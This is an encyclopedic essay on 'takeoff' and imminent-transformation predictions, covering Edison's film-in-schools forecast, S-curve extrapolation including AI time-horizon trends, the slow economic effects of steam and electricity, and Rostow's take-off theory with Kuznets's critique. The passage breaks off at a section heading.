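# "Takeoff" and imminent-transformation language about technology, and how past predictions turned out

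## What a prediction of transformation claims

A transformation claim is a prediction that a technology will soon change most of economic or social life. Inventors, investors, journalists and governments have made such claims for about two centuries, first about steam and electricity, later about nuclear power and computers, and now about artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1950s many of these claims have used the aviation term "takeoff". The economist Walt Rostow used "take-off" for the two or three decades in which an economy shifts to sustained growth. In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, or to its effects on the world. Such predictions are hard to check against events because a single sentence often contains several predictions with different dates.

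### One claim taken apart

Thomas Edison made an unusually clear prediction in July 1913. He told an interviewer that books "will soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would be "completely changed inside of ten years". The interview, which a newspaper also printed as *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, contains everything needed to check a prediction of this kind. Edison said what would change (films would replace schoolbooks), by when (July 1923 at the latest), by how much (film could teach every branch of human knowledge, leaving no need for books), and by what mechanism (pupils would learn through the eye).

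In 1923 schools still taught from books. Edison's prediction failed because he had thought hard about how to supply films but had given much less thought to why teachers and school boards would rearrange their work around a projector. The interviews in *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) show that he had a list of about 4,000 subjects to film and planned to rent sets of pictures to schools for eight dollars a week. In 1925 he explained that educators had "failed to respond", and then predicted that textbooks would no longer be the main medium of teaching in another ten years. The Educational Screen, a magazine about film in teaching, later called his original claim a "pompous absurdity".

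Edison's prediction had a date, so people could check whether it had failed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far into an undefined future that nobody can verify them now. A prediction with no date can never be overdue, and almost any change can count as success if the prediction doesn't say how to measure it.

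### Four dates

"Ten years" until what? A new technology has at least four dates that a forecaster might mean:

- **First demonstration:** a working example exists.
- **First sale:** people outside the inventor's workshop can buy it.
- **Wide use:** some stated share of the possible users have it and use it.
- **Visible effect on the economy:** the technology shows up in figures for output or productivity.

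When Edison spoke, film had long passed the first two. Cinemas were open, and he was promoting a projector for the home. He predicted wide use in one institution, and film's success as entertainment was weak evidence for that.

The gaps between these dates can be very long. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, traced them for steam in Britain. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, and its contribution to productivity growth peaked between 1850 and 1870. Someone who predicted in 1769 that steam would remake British industry would have been right, but steam's largest contribution to productivity growth came 80 years or more later. In the United States, electricity took about 40 years to go from the first commercial generating stations to its main boost to growth.

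Even the starting date is a choice. Mines were using Thomas Newcomen's engines before Watt's patent, so a historian who counts from Newcomen finds a longer lag than one who counts from Watt. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries its diffusion. They call the time between its invention and its use in a given place, or by a given share of users, its adoption lag. To measure either one, a researcher has to state a starting point and a share of users.

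### Exponential growth and the S-curve

Forecasters often get their dates by extending a trend. The two shapes they use most are the exponential, in which a quantity grows by a constant proportion in each period, and the S-curve (also called a sigmoid), in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve. Its growth at any moment equals

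growth rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling) × current level.

While the level is far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly that of an exponential. As the level nears the ceiling, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The turning point of a logistic curve, where growth begins to slow, comes at half the ceiling.

Suppose something starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year, so that it doubles about every two years.

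| Years elapsed | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 523 | 92 |

After five years the lowest figure is within about 5% of the highest, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After twenty years the exponential is twelve times as high as the S-curve with the lower ceiling. The year-five data therefore provide almost no evidence about which of these very different futures to expect.

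Better early data would not necessarily show where growth will level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early observations reveal much about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. They constructed a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish a low-ceiling curve from a high-ceiling one. Adoption data have a further problem, since the first buyers of a product may differ from everybody else. If they do, their behaviour gives no information about when, or whether, the majority will follow.

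Forecasters who fit S-curves to partial data also tend to place the turning point too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues saw this in a simulated epidemic, where each later forecast moved the estimated turning point later, until the actual turning point arrived. The same error occurs in real forecasts. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper forecast a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but the count was at least ten times that by September 2021.

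People are now having the same argument about AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. METR (2026) found that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. The longest measured horizon then rose from about five hours to 12. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, judged that the new result seemed to undo a recent argument against exponential growth, although measurements near the limit of METR's tasks are noisy. This fits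 the pattern of turning points announced too early, but it does not prove that the trend has no ceiling.

Sometimes the ceiling on a trend is known beforehand. The share of households that own a telephone cannot pass 100%, so a forecaster who extrapolates it exponentially has made a plain mistake. Quantities such as computing power per dollar have no such obvious limit, and forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from knowledge of the technology because they cannot read it off the curve.

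### From a technology to the economy

The boldest transformation claims concern the whole economy and are usually about what economists call a general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) identified three features of such technologies. Many sectors use them, they have room to keep improving, and they make research in those sectors more productive, which leads to further inventions. The paper's historical examples are the steam engine and the electric motor, and its modern example is semiconductors. The third feature helps explain the long lags, since much of the benefit depends on inventions that other people have yet to make. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that when a technology's makers and users deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions, both sides will innovate too little and too late.

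Two measures show whether the economy has changed. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, though historians often have to use output per worker instead. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. In Crafts's figures for Britain between 1780 and 1831, for example, output grew 1.7% a year. Growth in capital accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that and growth in labour for 0.8, which leaves 0.3 for TFP. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes better technology, better organisation and any errors in the other figures.

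Splitting growth up in this way is called growth accounting, and economists can also use it to isolate a single technology. In simplified form, its yearly contribution to labour productivity growth is

(its share of national income × growth of its capital per worker) + (its share of output × growth of its own efficiency).

Britain's early railways added more to economic growth after their fastest expansion than during it. Between 1830 and 1850 railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, but railway profits were only 0.6% of national income, so this growth contributed only 0.14 percentage points a year (0.6% of 22.8). Efficiency gains added 0.02. Over the next two decades growth of railway capital per worker fell to 5.9% a year, yet the railways' total contribution rose from 0.16 to 0.26 points because they had become a much larger part of the economy.

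If a technology's capital earns 2% of national income, the amount of that capital per worker would have to grow by 50% a year for investment alone to add one percentage point to annual productivity growth. A forecaster who predicts a larger boost should explain how that share of income will grow or how gains will spread to other sectors.

Crafts acknowledged the formula's limits. He did not try to measure spillovers, which are gains in other firms that nobody pays the technology's makers for, such as those from redesigning a factory after electric motors replaced its steam engine. The formula also measures how much of the recorded growth came through a technology, not how much slower growth would have been without it. The latter is harder to estimate because it requires working out where the investment would otherwise have gone.

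### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

Technology forecasts usually affect the events they predict, because the people who hear them include those who will build, fund or buy the technology. The sociology of expectations studies this effect. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) follows promises through a company research project, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Its central finding is that promises turn into requirements. People who make a promise win protection for their project, and then have to deliver what they promised.

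*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to define the study of technological expectations. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, read such work as showing that expectations attract support and money and build agreement about future opportunities and risks. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applied the idea to essays by the heads of two AI companies. In Barkett's account, a promise attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make its fulfilment more likely.

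Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a microchip would keep multiplying at a steady rate. Chipmakers believed him and planned accordingly. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. So Moore and his associates, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of innovation. An equipment maker could then aim at the same target as other firms without seeing their plans. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes Moore's later view that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

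It is debatable how much Moore's law helped make itself come true. Mollick (2006) pointed out that the praise for the law does not match its record as a forecast. Pollock and Williams objected to the idea that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it. Belief does not make transistors smaller, and newcomers can disrupt an agreed plan. Edison's case suggests that the audience must also be able to carry out the prediction and have a reason to do so. Moore's audience of engineers and suppliers could act on his prediction and stood to profit from it, whereas Edison needed the support of school boards, which his fame did not persuade.

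Pollock and Williams cite earlier research which found that promoters set their first promises high to attract sponsors and get onto agendas, so a missed date need not mean that the forecaster was ignorant. A prediction that came true may have done so partly because of the money it raised. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing on financial markets, described the opposite effect, in which using a theory makes the world fit it less well.

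### Three ways to miss

A dated prediction of transformation can be wrong because the change comes early, late or never. "Never" is always provisional, since the change could still come, and the line between "late" and "never" often depends on how much change was predicted. Video is now well established in classrooms, so a weak version of Edison's prediction came true decades late, but his actual prediction, that schoolbooks would become obsolete, has not come true.

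Forecasts that prove too cautious belong in the record as much as Edison's, though they attract less ridicule and are easier to overlook. Early in 2026, one AI forecaster gave a median estimate of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, already somewhat above what the long-run trend implied. About a month later, the forecaster wrote in a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the estimate had been too low.

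## Steam and electricity, 1769 to 1930

Nineteenth-century writers often said that the railway and the telegraph had "annihilated" space and time. The American historian Henry Adams still used the phrase in 1909, with some reason. In *A Law of Acceleration* (Adams, 1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he recalled that before he was six he had seen four "impossibilities" become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph.

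Early electric motors could hardly compete with steam engines on the cost of energy, so their supporters made a social argument for them. According to *How They Won the Market*, a history of that competition, they expected the motor to make industry less centralised and bring back small businesses and craft shops. Electric power did help to reorganise American industry in the 1920s, but around assembly lines and mass production.

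### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

Adams tried to measure the speed of change and extrapolate it. He used the useful power the world got from coal as his measure, and reckoned that it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Some of that growth came from mining more coal and some from better engines, since a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved that figure for each earlier decade and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

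He then projected the rate into the future. He wrote that Americans alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power" and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. By the same rule, a ship in 2005 would have about 31 million horsepower, and no ship has come close.

To anyone who said such growth had to stop, Adams could fairly reply that John Stuart Mill and two generations after him had expected a stationary period to follow the explosion of new power, and had been wrong for fifty years. But Adams could not know at what level growth would stop, and it was already slowing in Britain, which had used steam longest. By Crafts's figures, steam power in British industry doubled about every 11 years between 1830 and 1870, and about every 17 years between 1870 and 1907.

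Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (Adams, 1909), he extended the idea from coal to human thought. He borrowed the notion of phases from physics, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and supposed that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the one before it:

- **Mechanical Phase:** 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- **Electric Phase:** the square root of 300, or about 17½ years, ending in 1917.
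- **Ethereal Phase:** the square root of 17½, or about four years, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another century. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about four and a half years, and the series would end in about 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat him as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity, a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. In their summary, Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. But the first end date he gave was 1921, and he used the straight-line phrase for the twentieth century as a whole.

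The calculation has a mathematical flaw, because the answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Under Adams's law, both remaining phases end by 1905 if the calculation is done in months, which is before he wrote the essay, and by about 1978 if it is done in decades.

Adams gave his prediction a date but did not commit himself on what would happen at the limit, so almost any event could have counted as its fulfilment. Thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". He left it to physicists to assign new values if his own did not fit the facts.

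### Steam in the British economy

Steam power grew quickly in percentage terms for most of the nineteenth century, but from a very small base. Crafts took these figures for British industry mainly from research by J. W. Kanefsky. The 1760 cost is for an engine at a mine, and the other costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
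|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

In 1830, when steam power caught up with water power, steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Crafts estimated that steam, including the railways, added only 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, 80 years or more after Watt's patent. It then fell to 0.21 points between 1870 and 1910.

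The last of these periods shows how Crafts got from the price of power to its effect on growth. In 1900 prices, a year's use of one horsepower cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. He multiplied the difference by the horsepower in use at the end of the period:

(£7.9 − £4.0) × 9.659 million = £37.67 million, or 1.84% of GDP.

Economic historians call this amount a social saving, meaning the extra cost to the country of getting the same power from the older engines. Spread over 40 years, 1.84% of GDP comes to about 0.05% a year. British industry also installed more engines. Steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year and income from the engines was 2.2% of national income, which adds another 0.09 points. Stationary engines therefore contributed 0.14 points, and railways contributed the other 0.07.

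Halving the price of industry's main source of power had little effect because power was a small part of the economy's costs. Even at the 1870 price, all the steam power that British industry used in 1910 would have cost less than 4% of GDP, so making it free could not have saved more than that. Any larger effect had to come from what people did with the power.

### Why steam took so long

The early steam engines were expensive to run because they used so much coal. The Newcomen engines that preceded Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's low-pressure engines burned 12.5. Engineers later cut this to 5 pounds with high-pressure engines in the middle of the nineteenth century, and to 2 pounds with very high pressure early in the twentieth.

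High-pressure steam engines required much better boilers. Arthur Woolf pioneered these engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines paid very high prices for coal. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and less to gain, so high-pressure engines did not pay there until the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when progress in the theory of heat explained why it worked.

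Water power was cheap, and British industry used nearly twice as much of it in 1870 as in 1800. In the United States, steam did not become cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s, and it did not overtake water until the 1860s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

Railways spread much faster than stationary engines. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had its main trunk routes and about 7,000 miles of track. By 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP. A claim that year that steam had transformed the country within a generation would have been right about travel but wrong about economic output.

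Crafts did not measure spillovers, so his figures may understate steam's importance. He argued that spillovers were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed the major textile machinery advances for other power sources, and canals had already made Birmingham and Manchester into industrial centres. Spillovers probably mattered more later. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave smooth and continuous power that suited larger factories, and steamships made it cheaper for countries to specialise and trade. Including these gains would increase steam's total effect and place more of it after 1850.

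Some economists have blamed a slowdown in British growth late in the nineteenth century on the gains from steam running out. Crafts found little support for this. The contribution of additional steam engines to productivity growth in industry rose from 0.11 percentage points a year in 1830–70 to 0.20 in 1870–1910. He concluded that steam's effect was never large enough to dominate British growth, which also helps to explain why historians now find modest growth during the industrial revolution.

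### From the first power stations to the electric factory

Electricity had a shorter delay. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* dates Thomas Edison's generating stations in Manhattan and London to 1881. He was selling electricity within a year, and a year later the first electric motors were driving factory machinery. Yet in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Steam engines still supplied around 80%, according to Devine (1983).

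Electricity's share of power in American manufacturing then rose quickly, to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Motors had taken almost two decades to reach their first 5%, and they took about as long again to reach half.

Homes and farms got electricity at different rates. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) estimates that nearly 70% of American households had electric service in 1929. Only about 10% of farms had it by 1930. A forecast in 1900 that electricity would be in general use within thirty years would have been right for factories, mostly right for homes and badly wrong for farms.

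The design of steam-driven factories helps explain why they hesitated to adopt electricity. One large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts and more shafts carried the motion to every machine, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Repairing or altering one part could require stopping the whole plant.

Manufacturers electrified in three steps, though many skipped one:

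1. **A motor in place of the engine.** Some textile firms around 1900 simply used an electric motor to turn the existing shafts. The rest of the factory stayed as it was.
2. **Group drive.** The owner divided the shafting into sections and gave each its own motor, which drove a group of related machines. This remained the fashion until the 1920s.
3. **Unit drive.** Each machine got its own motor, and the shafts and belts disappeared.

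Most of the benefit came with the last step. Once wires carried the power, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, so that materials moved in one direction. They could spread the factory over a single storey and make the building lighter, because its walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts. One department could also stop for repairs while the others carried on.

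*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites two figures that show why a factory's layout mattered more than its motor. Devine estimated that energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of a manufacturer's production costs, so even a large cut in the price of power would have saved little. Moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 study by the economist Harry Jerome. A manager who put a motor on the old shaft could save some of the energy cost, but could reduce the cost of moving materials only by rearranging the factory.

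### Why owners kept their old plants

David and Wright argued that factories were slow to electrify at first largely because it was unprofitable to replace steam-driven or water-driven plants that still worked, even where a new electric plant would have been better.

In an invented example, an old mill spends $80 on wages, materials and power to make a batch of cloth. A new electric mill would spend $60, plus $30 for the batch's share of construction costs. Someone building a first mill would choose the electric design, because a new mill of the old type would also have construction costs. An owner who already has the old mill has spent that money and cannot get it back. The owner therefore compares $80 with $90, and keeps the old mill until it wears out or an electric mill would save more than $30 a batch in running costs.

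Combining old and new equipment also limited the benefits of electricity. A firm that added a few motors to a building full of shafts still could not move its machines freely. Investment was strong in the 1920s, and many firms built new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start.

Damron's study of factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 supports this explanation and adds others. Steam-powered cotton mills were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, which fits the idea that past investment held owners back. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 kilometres away, but those in between were no more likely to. Manufacturers in large parts of the state were far from any transmission line and would have had to generate power on site. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships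 or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital invested. Damron suggests that some owners could not raise the money, though firms that needed a lot of capital may also have been the ones that chose to incorporate.

### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much is produced from a given amount of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before the end of the First World War. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

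David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, which had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. They used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast in it, and growth that springs up in scattered places, like mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s fit the yeast pattern, which suggested a common cause.

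Electrification is a plausible reason that the amount of capital per unit of output fell in the 1920s, because it should have let firms produce more with less fixed capital. The ratio fell in all but two of 17 major industry groups, after rising in all 17 during the first decade of the century. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

David and Wright thought the technology also needed electricity to become cheap, which depended partly on politics. Regulation of utilities largely moved from individual towns to the states, which allowed utilities to build regional networks. Holding companies brought in investors' money. After 1914–17 the real price of electricity fell substantially, and central power stations overtook the generators that factories ran for themselves.

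Labour became expensive at about the same time. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of that movement, and laws passed in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and tried harder to keep the people they hired. This suited electrified factories, where materials moved quickly and one unreliable worker could hold up many others.

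David and Wright argued that the two changes had separate origins and reinforced each other. Across industries, output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per worker should have risen fastest where output per unit of capital rose slowest. The pattern is evidence that something was making both workers and capital more productive, but it does not show how much of the gain came from motors and how much from new ways of managing people.

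In Britain, total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. British industry had been slow to get cheap power because the country lacked a national grid until about 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. David and Wright explained this rapid catch-up by arguing that a later adopter can take up a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

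But the quicker adoption did not bring a surge as large as America's. David and Wright pointed to American high schools, which were producing young people who could learn new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. Britain also had an overvalued currency and had lost export markets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of education.

Because so much depended on circumstances, David and Wright were cautious about using electricity as a timetable for other technologies. David had earlier compared the dynamo with the computer. He and Wright later wrote that the similarity might justify patience with computers but could not show when, or whether, productivity would surge.

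### How much of the surge was electricity?

Later work has confirmed that the surge was as sharp as David and Wright had thought, but suggests that electricity played a smaller part in it. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated the American figures for 38 industries, using better estimates of workers' education and experience. They found no TFP growth in manufacturing between 1909 and 1919, and growth of 4.7% a year between 1919 and 1929.

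Bakker and colleagues then estimated how much electricity contributed to TFP growth in the whole private economy, which was 1.63% a year in the 1920s. Makers of electrical machinery and electric utilities contributed 0.07 percentage points through their own rising efficiency. Among other manufacturers, productivity had accelerated more in industries that added more motor power per hour of labour, and the researchers estimated that this spillover contributed 0.16 points. The total of 0.23 points is about 14% of the growth.

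Their method may miss some of electricity's contribution, because a comparison between industries can detect only gains that were larger in some industries than in others. If knowledge of better factory layouts helped all industries equally, as the image of yeast implies, the comparison would not attribute that gain to electricity. Bakker and colleagues advised caution about the spillover estimate. Damron reviews growth-accounting studies, including the published version of their paper, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), and attributes between a quarter and a half of TFP growth in manufacturing alone to electricity.

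Damron uses data on individual factories, which earlier researchers lacked because the original returns of the American manufacturing census for these years no longer exist. He follows 714 cotton mills through reports published by the state of North Carolina. In 1905, 5% of the state's textile producers used electricity, and by 1926, 83% did.

Electrified mills produced 13% more per worker than the others, but well-managed mills may have been both more productive and quicker to electrify. Damron therefore compared the changes in each mill when it adopted electricity with the changes in mills that did not adopt it at that time. By this measure, labour productivity rose by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between mills, but not for other changes that coincided with electrification, such as a new manager.

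The mills used more power and more spindles per worker after they electrified, but this explains little of the gain. Damron found no sign that they ran more night shifts or made better cloth. Mills that relied on electricity alone were more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. By elimination, these findings suggest that the gain came from rearranging the factory, which Damron could not observe directly.

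Workers shared the gains unevenly. When a mill electrified, pay rose by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and about 3.5% for the best-paid women, but did not change for the lowest-paid of either sex. In other industries, electrified factories paid 16% more on average than those without electricity but produced over 30% more per worker, so a smaller share of their output went to wages. The differences in pay and output per worker were both smaller when Damron followed the same factories over time.

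A gain of 9% is large for a single mill but small compared with the surge. Electricity's share of factory power rose by about 30 percentage points in the 1920s. If the factories behind that rise had all gained 9%, TFP in manufacturing would have increased by about 3% over the decade, less than it actually grew in a single year. This rough calculation leaves out newly built factories, which could take fuller advantage of electricity than converted ones. It also leaves out factories that already had motors in 1919 and switched from group to unit drive during the decade, because the switch did not change their share of electric power.

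## Rostow's "take-off" and what later data did to it

The economist Walt Rostow argued that every industrial country had once gone through a lasting change across its whole economy, nearly as quick as the large, sudden rise in American factory productivity in the 1920s. He called this change the take-off and dated Britain's to the two decades after 1783, when industry still got far more of its power from water than from steam.

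### From a phrase to five stages

According to Smith, in *Historical growth modelling*, Rostow first used the term "take-off" in a 1952 book on economic growth. He then meant a rise in the amount and productivity of investment that was large enough to keep raising income per head. In June 1955 he wrote a paper, *The take-off into self-sustained growth*, for the Center for International Studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In an article of nearly the same name, published in the Economic Journal in March 1956, he turned the idea into a historical hypothesis. He proposed that growth centres on two or three decades in which an economy and its society change so much that later growth is "more or less automatic".

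The 1956 article had three stages, which were roughly before, during and after. By the time of *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1959) there were five, and his book of the same title made them famous a year later:

1. **Traditional society.** Without modern science there is a ceiling on output per head, and growing food takes three-quarters or more of the workforce.
2. **Preconditions for take-off.** Transport and farming improve, banks appear, and a national government forms that is willing to promote industry.
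3. **Take-off.** A few industries adopt modern methods and grow fast, and growth becomes the economy's normal condition.
4. **Drive to maturity.** Modern technology spreads to most of the economy. Rostow thought a country reached maturity about sixty years after its take-off began.
5. **High mass consumption.** Cars, household appliances and services become the leading industries, as they did in the United States in the 1920s.

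In the book, Rostow said a take-off required three things to happen together. Productive investment had to rise from about 5% of national income or less to over 10%. At least one substantial manufacturing industry had to grow quickly. The country also needed political and social institutions, existing or new, that would spread the effects of that growth and sustain it. Deaver (1970) quotes the three conditions in full in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*.

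The two percentages fit a growth formula that economists commonly used in the 1950s:

growth of output = share of income invested ÷ capital needed for each extra unit of yearly output.

In an invented example, a country needs £3.50 of new capital to produce an extra £1 a year, and its population grows by 1.2% a year. If it invests 5% of its income, output grows by 1.4% a year, barely faster than the population. If it invests 10%, output grows by 2.9% and income per head rises by about 1.7% a year.

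Rostow called the fast-growing industries "leading sectors". Cotton textiles led in Britain and New England, railways in France, Germany, Canada and Russia, and timber and railways in Sweden. He held that every such industry eventually slows down, so growth continues only if new ones replace it. Steel, chemicals and electricity followed the railways.

### What the aeroplane adds

Simon Kuznets, a Harvard economist and one of Rostow's main critics, described the image behind the word "take-off". Checking and fuelling the aircraft are the preconditions. The engines then drive it faster along a brief run until it rises, and after that it flies on by itself. Paul Samuelson's widely used textbook compared the stage to the speed an aeroplane must reach before it can leave the ground.

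The term "take-off" implies three things that "growth" does not. An economy must reach a threshold before it can take off, it crosses that threshold quickly, and it then keeps growing without another push. If these claims are right, historical figures should show growth rising sharply at a particular date, with no long relapse afterwards. Some of Rostow's critics doubted the third claim from the start, and suggested that an economy might abandon a take-off or seem for years to be about to begin one.

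The image also suited a political purpose. Rostow subtitled his book "A Non-Communist Manifesto" and presented his stages as an alternative to Marx's theory of history. In a later memoir, *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, he described how he and his MIT colleagues pressed for more American aid to poor countries from 1953 until President Kennedy took up the cause in 1961. They argued that successful development would make those countries less open to communism. The take-off gave the policy an end point, because a country that had reached self-sustained growth would no longer need cheap loans. The Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on communist societies at their MIT centre, while private foundations paid for the centre's work on development. Rostow joined the government in 1961 and later became national security adviser.

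Rostow applied his theory to the present as well as the past. He wrote in *The Five Stages of Growth*, the summary chapter of his book, that India and China had both launched their take-offs during the 1950s (Rostow, 1960). China ended that decade in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, its government's attempt to industrialise rapidly.

Kemp (1960), a Trotskyist critic, complained that Rostow left himself "plenty of escape routes" by adding imprecise qualifications. He had a point, since in the same chapter Rostow writes that investment "may rise from, say, 5%" and then allows for countries such as Canada and Argentina where it was higher before the take-off began.

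### Kuznets asks for evidence

The International Economic Association held a conference on the theory in Konstanz, Germany, in 1960. In his paper for it, *Notes on the Take-Off* (Kuznets, 1963), Kuznets regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from older kinds. He wanted each stage to have measurable features unique to it, and he thought that much of what Rostow credited to the take-off had already happened during the preconditions stage.

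The investment rate was the easiest feature of the take-off to check. Kuznets gathered long-run estimates by researchers in many countries, and Deaver compared them with Rostow's dates. The estimates measure investment, minus depreciation, as a share of national product.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Investment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 4% in 1700–40, 5.5% in 1740–70, 6.5% in 1770–1800, 10% only in the 1860s |
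| Germany | 1850–73 | Already 8.4% in 1851–60, and 11.6% in 1871–80 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | About 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, and still below 10% in 1918 |
| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10% for most of 1900–30, then below it until 1945 |

Canada fitted the theory fairly well, and the American figures began too late to test it. Britain, the country Rostow knew best and the first to industrialise, took about a century to make a change he had placed within twenty years. Kuznets still called the evidence inconclusive, because some of Rostow's proposed take-off periods had no figures.

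Rostow could reply that he had never meant the investment rate to matter so much. In 1959 he had already described the 10% test as "essentially tautological", since an economy that keeps growing also keeps investing. He later wrote that high investment was at least as much a result of growth in the leading sectors as a cause of it. The economist Albert Fishlow concluded in 1965 that there were two theories of take-off, one about total investment and the other about particular industries, and that Rostow had never connected them.

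Kuznets's figures do not refute Rostow's theory about industries, but the theory had other problems. Rostow believed that railways had helped create an American machinery industry before 1860, but Fishlow pointed out that nearly all locomotive builders had started by making machines for textile mills and steamboats. At Konstanz the economist Robert Solow asked what rules of behaviour and starting conditions would produce a take-off. Rostow named some, such as a minimum stock of transport and other basic facilities, but conceded that the problem might not be soluble, because growth came from economic, social and political changes acting on one another. Without an answer, economists could label a take-off after it had happened but could not reliably tell whether a country was about to have one.

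### How cotton came to count double

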